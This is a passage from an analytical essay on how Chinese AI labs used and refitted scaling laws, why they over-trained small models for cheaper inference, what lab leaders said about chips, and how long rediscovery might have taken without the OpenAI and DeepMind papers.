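A coefficient fitted in one lab reflects that lab's text, tokenizer, schedule and way of counting compute. A lab that repeats the method on its own models gets coefficients that reflect its own conditions. Ant Group's test on a 12-billion-parameter MoE model is the best evidence that this matters. Refitting removed most of the error in both StepFun's and DeepSeek's laws for training settings, so the form of each law was good enough and the coefficients were the main source of error.

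*(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li and colleagues, gives similar evidence. Of the papers it examined, 45 used a power law, yet their conclusions differ. The survey proposes a checklist for reporting the details of a fit.

Hu and colleagues, who developed MiniCPM, accept that coefficients vary between model families. They suggest comparing laws by the optimal ratio of text to parameters instead, because it doesn't depend on the values of the loss. The ratio makes laws easier to compare, but copying it is no safer than copying the coefficients, since it ranges from 13 to 330 among the Chinese laws in the table.

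### The same text for every size

Chinese developers usually prepared one body of text and trained every model in a family on about the same amount of it. If a scaling law had set both the size and the amount of text for each model, the larger models would have been trained on more text.

| Family | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest and largest | Extra text for the largest if text grew with size |
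|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 371 and 200 | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek LLM | 7 and 67 billion | 2 trillion | 286 and 30 | 9.6 times |
| Yi | 6 and 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 517 and 91 | 5.7 times |
| MiniCPM | 1.2 and 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | 917 and 458 | 2 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 18 trillion | 36,000 and 250 | 144 times |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 13 and 49 billion activated | 32 and 33 trillion | 2,500 and 670 | 3.8 times |

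(The Qwen2.5 row assumes that every size trained on the whole collection.)

The labs could therefore have used a scaling law to choose the ratio of training tokens to parameters for at most one model in each family, most plausibly the largest. Of the largest models, only DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model comes near a compute-optimal ratio for dense models. Training different model sizes on the same number of tokens is not unique to Chinese labs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 15 trillion tokens for both the 8-billion and the 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.

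Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the Qwen team expanded its collection of good training text from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, partly with text that its earlier models had filtered or written. It kept its largest open model at 72 billion parameters. If that model trained on the full collection both times, its training compute rose about 2.6-fold, entirely because of the extra text. Under DeepMind's rule that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, the same increase in compute would have gone to a model with about 115 billion parameters.

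### Laws that set a size and laws reported afterwards

Hunyuan-Large is still the clearest case of a lab using a scaling law to set a model's size. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* similarly describes the model's sparse design as "derived from empirical scaling law analysis", but the scaling law it reports covers only the number of experts.

WeLM's developers followed the advice in the Chinchilla paper without fitting their own scaling law. The reports on Baichuan 2, MiniCPM and MAP-Neo each include a scaling law, but it did not determine the model's size.

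Qwen may have relied on its scaling laws more than its publications show. The team says earlier studies used scaling laws mainly to choose model sizes, while it used them to choose training settings. Its experiments covered dense models with 44 million to 14 billion parameters and MoE models with up to 1 billion activated parameters, trained on 0.8 billion to 600 billion tokens. The team then used the predicted settings to model the final loss.

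The Qwen team also used scaling laws to predict how MoE models would compare with dense ones. It adjusted both the activated and the total parameters until an MoE model matched a chosen dense model, such as Qwen2.5-72B. The team was therefore choosing a model size to meet a performance target instead of a compute budget. Its account of the scaling laws gives no coefficients and no sizes for these MoE models, and Alibaba offers the models only as a paid service, so outsiders can't check how closely the team followed the prediction.

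Omissions from a report are weak evidence about how Qwen's developers, or any others, planned their models. Developers write their reports after training, when a calculation made for comparison can look like a plan, and they have reasons to keep useful calculations private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, denied having such reasons in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, saying that the company loses nothing by publishing papers. But being willing to publish doesn't mean that DeepSeek publishes everything.

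### Paying more in training to save in use

Most of these models are smaller than the compute-optimal size under any of the scaling laws, and 01.AI explains why more fully than most labs do. It wanted a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory but large enough for complex reasoning. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 34-billion-parameter model takes up 17 gigabytes and fits on the card, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 35 gigabytes.

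The team made up for the smaller size by training the model on 3.1 trillion tokens, though it put the compute-optimal amount for that size at "around 1T". (Chinchilla's ratio gives 0.68 trillion.) Yi-34B used about as much training compute as Chinchilla, with half the parameters and more than twice the text.

The refitted DeepMind equation gives a rough price for this choice. A compute-optimal model with 68 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with about $5.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while Yi-34B took $6.32 \times 10^{23}$. So 01.AI paid 25% more in training and halved the compute needed for each token in use. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the extra training pays for itself after

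$$\frac{1.27 \times 10^{23}}{2 \times (68 - 34) \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.9 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

In practice it pays off sooner, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of running a model to DeepMind's law to find the cheapest model of a given quality. One of its examples assumes that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts but only 1% in generating answers, and that a typical request has 70 tokens of input and 215 of output. If the price per hour of chip time is the same throughout, Yi-34B would break even after about 50 billion tokens, or 180 million requests.

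An over-trained model is still possible to forecast. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal in DeepMind's equation and $r$ is the number of tokens per parameter, the loss becomes

$$L = E + \left(A\,r^{\alpha/2} + B\,r^{-\alpha/2}\right)\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\alpha/2}$$

Over-training changes the bracket but not the exponent of $C$. A lab can therefore choose the ratio of tokens to parameters that suits its customers, train small models at that ratio, and extrapolate the line to larger ones. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports an experiment with models of 11 million to 411 million parameters, trained on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. On logarithmic axes, the reducible losses at different ratios fell along nearly parallel lines. Qwen2.5's smaller models have ratios far above that range, and DeepMind's equation is less reliable there.

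Customers also influenced Qwen's model sizes directly. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, the team's technical lead, Lin Junyang, said that its small models began with an internal model of 1.8 billion parameters, which the team used for experiments because it lacked the resources to run every test at 7 billion. The team released the model so that students could afford to work with it. Phone makers then said that 7 billion was too big and 1.8 billion too small, and asked for a model of 3 to 4 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

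### What the lab leaders say about scaling and chips

In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin said that in 70 to 80 years of AI research, "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law". Yang also said that dense and MoE models follow two different laws, and that developers compete by changing the relationships within a law to get more from their compute. Moonshot's later work on sparsity fits that description.

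Yang also expected to reach a model of $10^{26}$ FLOP within a year. Kimi K2, released 17 months later, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$, roughly a thirtieth of that. By late 2024 Yang was saying that the law still held but priorities were shifting (KrASIA, *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*). At the 2026 conference, Yang spoke about getting more from each token and credited the Muon optimizer with a twofold improvement. In DeepMind's equation, that would have the same effect as doubling the training text, without using the extra compute.

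In the July 2024 interview, Liang criticized Chinese companies for waiting for the scaling law to arrive, as they had with Moore's Law, though Western researchers had worked to produce it. "We're used to Moore's Law falling out of the sky", Liang said. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two due to model structure and training and another factor of two due to data.

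If a lab's text is half as effective as DeepMind's, $B$ in DeepMind's equation rises by 29%. With the refitted exponents, the best plan for the same budget then has a 30% smaller model and 43% more text. If such a lab copied foreign coefficients, it would expect too low a loss and build too large a model.

Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A leaked record of a meeting with investors in May 2026 suggests that he still held this view. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Liang attributes Chinese labs' lag to limited compute. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang sees "no ceiling to the scaling of language models". He has not confirmed the recording on which the translation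 is based.

Lin's account shows how a shortage of chips affects planning. Lin guessed that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute and said that they put a huge amount of it into research, while at Qwen, serving customers "already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Under DeepMind's rule, that much more compute would train a model 3 to 10 times larger on 3 to 10 times as much text. Qwen's team has still announced a plan to pass 10 trillion parameters, according to TrendForce.

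A lab that spends most of its compute on customers has a strong reason to over-train, because smaller models need fewer chips to serve and leave more for research. A lab with few customers and few chips should stay near the compute-optimal split. Chip limits can therefore push a developer either way, so over-training alone doesn't show that they influenced its choice. Meta, which faced no export controls, also over-trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

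DeepSeek's recent designs are equally hard to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token that V3.2 did and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. These savings would help any developer whose models process long documents, but they matter more to one that can't easily buy more chips.

Some Chinese labs can still get chips despite the shortage. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and Liang said the company could also "acquire some noncompliant chips" (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses both remarks). ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a June report that large Chinese companies increasingly buy export-controlled Nvidia B300 chips directly. StepFun had enough chips to use about 3 million H100 hours on its loss equation, slightly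 more hours than DeepSeek reported for training V3.

Liang told investors that the bottleneck in post-training was the time it takes to produce high-quality labelled data, not money or chips. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on this bottleneck.

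## Would Chinese labs have had this knowledge without the two papers?

Chinese developers took most of their formulas and fitting methods from OpenAI's 2020 paper and DeepMind's 2022 paper. That doesn't show that they needed the papers, since they might have worked out the same things somewhat later. How much later depends on what exactly one imagines away:

- OpenAI does its scaling research but keeps the 2020 paper private. It still releases and describes GPT-3.
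- DeepMind keeps Chinchilla private, and OpenAI's advice remains in print without a correction.
- Neither company does the research. GPT-3 then probably arrives later, or in a different size.
- No Western lab publishes research on large language models after 2019, although people in China can still see what the finished products do.

The knowledge has three parts: knowing that loss is predictable, knowing how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text, and having enough confidence in scale to spend the money. A lab can have one without the others. Huawei was confident enough to train PanGu-α in 2021 without fitting a scaling law. Baidu's researchers had measured predictable loss curves by 2017, but the company built no known large-model programme on them.

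### What was already public in 2019

Two academic studies came close to the scaling laws before OpenAI or DeepMind published theirs. In June 2019, Komatsuzaki, working alone at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *One Epoch Is All You Need* that developers should collect more text and train on it once, instead of training on the same text for dozens of passes. Komatsuzaki then asked how large the model should be for a given amount of compute.

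The experiment used three Transformers, with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters. Komatsuzaki plotted their losses against compute and noted over what stretch of training each size was the best of the three. The stretches overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and Komatsuzaki took a value near the middle, 5, as the target. With a fixed ratio, model and text grow together:

$$C = 6N \times 5N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{30}}$$

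Komatsuzaki's rule is DeepMind's 2022 rule with 5 training tokens per parameter instead of 20. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives 139 billion parameters and 0.69 trillion tokens. The refitted DeepMind equation predicts a loss of 1.979 for that plan, close to the optimum's 1.974 and well below Gopher's 2.000. Komatsuzaki's largest run used about a millionth of GPT-3's compute.

Some of this was luck, because three small models can't show that the best ratio stays the same when models grow a thousandfold, and the range for the largest one had no upper limit. Komatsuzaki largely assumed that the ratio was constant. Still, a lab that had believed the paper would have planned better than most labs did over the next two and a half years.

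Three months later, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied something Baidu's study lacked, a single law for model size and data. They started from two observations. With a fixed dataset, a larger model lowers the error along a power law until the error levels off at a value that depends on the data. With a fixed model, more data does the same, and the error levels off at a value that depends on the model. The simplest equation that behaves in both ways adds a floor to separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, exactly as DeepMind's did in 2022. (Rosenfeld and colleagues wrapped this in a further function so that the error of a tiny model would level off at random guessing.)

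They tested the law on six image datasets and three language datasets, training 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size on each. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters and trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia. When they fitted the law only to small combinations, with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, it predicted the results of the larger ones with a mean error of 0.5% on the Wikipedia text and 4.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

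At the end of the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss how to reach a given error with the least compute. If the number of passes over the data stays fixed, compute is proportional to $N \times D$, and minimising it gives the same condition as DeepMind's optimum. They offered this as one example of how their law could be used, and did not work out a plan for a large language model. They also repeated the text many times and kept the learning rate and other settings fixed at every size. A planner in 2019 would have found the right equation in their paper but no coefficients worth extrapolating to billions of parameters.

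OpenAI's team noted in its 2020 paper that this study had appeared after its own work was complete, so the two groups seem to have reached similar joint laws independently. DeepMind's team arrived at the same equation from a textbook decomposition of error, and the reference list of Hoffmann and colleagues includes neither of the 2019 studies nor Baidu's. They may have known the earlier work without citing it. Either way, people in several places were close to these results, and some of them had very little compute. (One of Rosenfeld's funders was the China–Singapore Suzhou Industrial Park.)

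### Could a Chinese lab have run the experiments?

Any company that could train one of the large Chinese models of 2021 could have afforded the experiments many times over. When Porian and colleagues recovered DeepMind's exponent, their final set of runs used about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and tuning the training settings used about as much again. The total is under 2% of the compute that Tencent's WeChat team used for WeLM. At the same efficiency, it would have taken WeLM's 128 chips about ten hours, though the real time would have been longer because small models use chips less efficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues also call their own methods "easy to reproduce in new settings".

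But labs may not run the right experiment soon, even if it is cheap. OpenAI, Google and DeepMind could all afford it, yet OpenAI's allocation rule went uncorrected for 26 months. OpenAI's mistakes also distort results most in small training runs. Two years after Chinchilla, Meituan's refit on small models still gave an exponent close to OpenAI's. Porian and colleagues already knew which answer they were trying to explain. A Chinese team working alone in 2021 could easily have made the same error as OpenAI and had no reason to doubt the result.

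The skill of Chinese researchers is another reason to expect a short delay. The teams at DeepSeek, StepFun and Ant Group that devised their own scaling laws could presumably have drawn an IsoFLOP curve without help, but all of those laws appeared from 2024 onwards. The earlier teams behind PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B had plenty of compute and could read OpenAI's method, yet they published no fit of their own. Perhaps they lacked interest more than ability, but without the papers they would have had even less reason to look for scaling laws.

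### Why the borrowed formulas prove little

The labs' extensive borrowing doesn't show that they couldn't have managed alone, because they would have borrowed either way. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on simultaneous discovery, Clancy points out that the people most capable of rediscovering something are also likely to hear about it, and then they have no reason to try. A refit of the scaling laws is therefore not independent invention, but it isn't evidence of dependence either.

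Baidu's 2017 study was public for 29 months before GPT-3, but no Chinese company is known to have scaled up a language model because of it. This is probably the best evidence that Chinese labs would have been much slower to use scaling laws without the two papers. It suggests that a power law, even one measured by Baidu, was not enough to persuade Chinese companies to spend money on larger models.

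Western companies with far more compute also ignored Baidu's curves. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, draws on nine models and interviews. It concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that such models are useful and that the gains from scaling are predictable. Baidu's failure to act on its own curves is therefore weak evidence about Chinese labs in particular.

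OpenAI's reasoning models provide a more recent test. The company released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to train such a model, and DeepSeek released R1, with a published method, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. In another of its examples, academics knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within about seven months, they scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. But DeepSeek in 2024 was a much stronger research group than most Chinese labs of 2020, so its speed is only a rough guide to the earlier period.

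Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute can lead in research. It credits modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google, and argues that such companies can run more experiments and pay more for the best researchers. In a footnote, it concedes that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but finds it telling that labs with a lot of compute made them anyway.

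For scaling laws, that list omits Baidu's measurements and the two academic studies of 2019. The argument explains the confidence to spend better than it explains the equations. A forecast of the loss at $10^{23}$ FLOP is mainly useful to someone who might use that much compute, so a rich lab, unlike a mathematician at Georgia Tech, had a motive to turn scattered power laws into a plan. By that reasoning, Chinese companies with large clusters would have had the same motive once they decided to build large models.

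### GPT-3 as a signal

As far as the record shows, GPT-3 itself led Chinese labs to build large models. Huawei presented PanGu-α eleven months later, using GPT-3, not the scaling-law paper, as its point of reference. The GPT-3 paper also includes a chart of loss falling as a power law in compute, so keeping the scaling-law paper private would not have hidden the basic finding for long.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than the field expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. He bases this on trends in training compute and the opinion of one researcher at an AI safety lab. He also guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. Interest in GPT-3 jumped when people began posting demonstrations on Twitter, not when the paper appeared. Searches about GPT-3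 made up a larger share of all searches in China than in any other region, but this is weak evidence because the measure can favour places with few searches.

According to Rethink Priorities, the main obstacles to building a model like GPT-3 were compute and then expertise in training at that scale. Chinese state-backed institutes helped provide the compute. Cottier mentions Peng Cheng Lab, which took part in PanGu-α, along with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhejiang Lab. If compute and engineering were the limiting factors, a few months without a scaling law would not have delayed these projects. However, Rethink Priorities found that insights were no great obstacle partly because most of them were public, so we can't infer from this finding what would have happened if they had been secret.

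The argument from GPT-3 also depends on OpenAI having done its scaling research. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 scaling law influenced GPT-3's size. Without that law's forecast, OpenAI might have hesitated to train a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and Chinese labs would then have had no example to follow.

### Could Chinese labs have gained from losing OpenAI's advice?

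OpenAI's rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data was wrong, so labs might have used less compute without it. Any saving would have been limited, because no Chinese lab is known to have applied the rule directly. The rule influenced labs through GPT-3, whose balance of model size and data they copied. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the habit of training on about 300 billion tokens to both OpenAI's paper and GPT-3's setup.

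OpenAI used $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3. By the refitted DeepMind equation, $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have reached the same loss if divided well between parameters and training tokens. A lab that copied GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters therefore wasted about 40% of its training compute. Rethink Priorities estimates that the saving could have been larger, with about a third of the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3.

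If OpenAI had kept its paper private, none of this would have changed, because GPT-3 would have had the same balance of parameters and training tokens, and Chinese teams would still have copied it. They could have gained only if OpenAI had never found the rule. Earlier models were trained on far more text per parameter than GPT-3. Komatsuzaki estimates at least 106 tokens per parameter for GPT-2 and 340 for Google's BERT, counting repeated passes over the same text. If OpenAI had spent GPT-3's compute budget at 106 tokens per parameter, on fresh text, it would have trained a model of 22 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the refitted equation, that would have wasted 23% of the compute instead of 40%. The model would also have been an eighth of GPT-3's size, so far more Chinese groups could have afforded to run a copy.

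OpenAI would have had to collect eight times as much text, though, and in 2020 it might have preferred a smaller budget. DeepMind may also have found the right answer when it did because it had OpenAI's wrong one to correct. DeepMind's paper opens with OpenAI's recommendation and the large models that followed from it.

### How often do others find the same thing?

Clancy's review of several attempts to count simultaneous discoveries properly offers a base rate for this kind of question. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where a shared database records nearly all finished work, more than one team independently discovered 2.9% of proteins.

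If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else discovers an idea, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. More people work on important ideas, and Clancy also calculates the odds for an annual chance of 10%. The 20-year figure then drops to 12%, but the median wait is still over six years. Applied directly to scaling laws, these odds would mean a far longer delay than people who have looked at the history would guess.

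The history suggests a higher rate. Baidu, Komatsuzaki, Rosenfeld and colleagues, and OpenAI all published related results within 25 months. They were not fully independent, since both of the 2019 studies cite Baidu's, and they did not find quite the same thing. Researchers have to choose how alike two discoveries must be to count as the same, and INSEAD Knowledge describes a dataset of 10,927 pairs of "paper twins" with four measures of similarity that let users set their own threshold. The OpenAI and Rosenfeld papers would be twins if judged by their equations, but not if judged by the size of their models and the advice a planner could take from them.

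Selection is also a problem, because people notice these four papers now that scaling laws are famous, but don't count the near misses for ideas that went nowhere. The same problem affects studies that find simultaneous discovery to be common. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) argues from citation data that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, as the sociologist Robert Merton had claimed from a list of 264 cases. Its sample is 12,564 papers that have at least 100 citations and displaced their most-cited reference. The sample can show that successful breakthroughs are often made more than once, but it leaves out discoveries that failed to attract attention, as Baidu's paper nearly did. Two papers that displace the same reference also aren't necessarily independent.

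Clancy suggests that the ideas most at risk of being missed are important ones that don't look important beforehand. Predictable loss seems to have been one of these until GPT-3 came out in May 2020. GPT-3 made it clear that large models were worth understanding, so the chance of rediscovery each year must have risen sharply. A world with GPT-3 but without the two papers would therefore be much closer to the real one than a world with neither.

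Wars are the nearest parallel to a world in which Western labs publish nothing. Clancy describes how citations to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85% in the First World War, and how the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. Research communities that are cut off from each other can miss each other's results for decades. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and found that people there had done a lot of work on such problems.

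AI labs know more about each other than those mathematicians did. They compete on the same benchmarks, can try each other's products and, as Epoch AI notes, share gossip and hire each other's staff. But a product shows only that something works. A user of Chinchilla could tell that it was good, and perhaps guess from its speed that it was small, but could not see that DeepMind had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The Cold War parallel therefore applies better to how labs divide a compute budget between model size and training data than to their confidence in scale. Without the two papers, Chinese labs might well have settled on different equations.

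### How long a delay?

The closest published estimate is Cottier's, from Rethink Priorities. He thinks that if OpenAI's papers had not appeared, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. The estimate covers any developer in the world, and the first would most likely have been Google or DeepMind. It does not cover DeepMind's correction. Cottier says many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

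The next table gives rough judgements of how many months later at least one Chinese lab would have had each kind of knowledge without the two papers. Each judgement has a range that should contain the true value about four times in five.

| What is missing | Loss is predictable | How to divide a budget | Confidence to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 paper only | 4 (0 to 12) | 0 (12 earlier to 12 later) | 0 (0 to 6) |
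| DeepMind's 2022 paper only | 0 (0 to 3) | 15 (6 to 30) | 0 (0 to 3) |
| Both companies' scaling research | 9 (3 to 24) | 6 (12 earlier to 30 later) | 12 (3 to 24) |
| All Western publications after 2019 | 12 (3 to 36) | 24 (9 to 60) | 9 (3 to 24) |

The four months in the top row are the time between OpenAI's scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper, which included its own power law. The nine months for a world without either company's research are Cottier's six plus three for the news to reach China and for someone there to take it seriously. If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 when it did, Chinese labs would have waited for another model to impress them, and Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early suggests a wait of about a year.

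The delay in learning how to divide a budget is the hardest to estimate. Without DeepMind's paper, labs would have kept reading wrong advice, and small refits could have appeared to confirm it. But PanGu-α and GLM-130B were both still improving when their training stopped, which was a warning sign. The number of teams training large models also grew quickly after 2022, so 15 months seems more likely than another 26. The range includes an earlier discovery because, if neither company had done the research, labs would have had no wrong rule to overcome, and Komatsuzaki's ratio of 5 might have found more readers.

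If Western labs had published nothing, Chinese labs would have had to find the right split of compute between model size and training data themselves, starting from Baidu's study and the two 2019 papers. The experiments cost little, so they might have found it within a year. But they might also have kept using the wrong split for several years, because they couldn't have discovered the mistake by looking at a competitor's product.

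Some of the delay would not have mattered, because Chinese labs were slow to use published results. Baichuan published the first Chinese loss forecast for a large language model covered here in September 2023. That was 44 months after OpenAI's paper, longer than any delay in the first column. WeLM's team acted on DeepMind's advice after six months, but DeepSeek published its own measurement of the best split of compute between model size and data 22 months after Chinchilla. Labs may have used the laws earlier without saying so, in which case a delay would have mattered more. A delay would have affected labs' confidence in building large models immediately, since Huawei was training a model of GPT-3's size within a year of seeing GPT-3.
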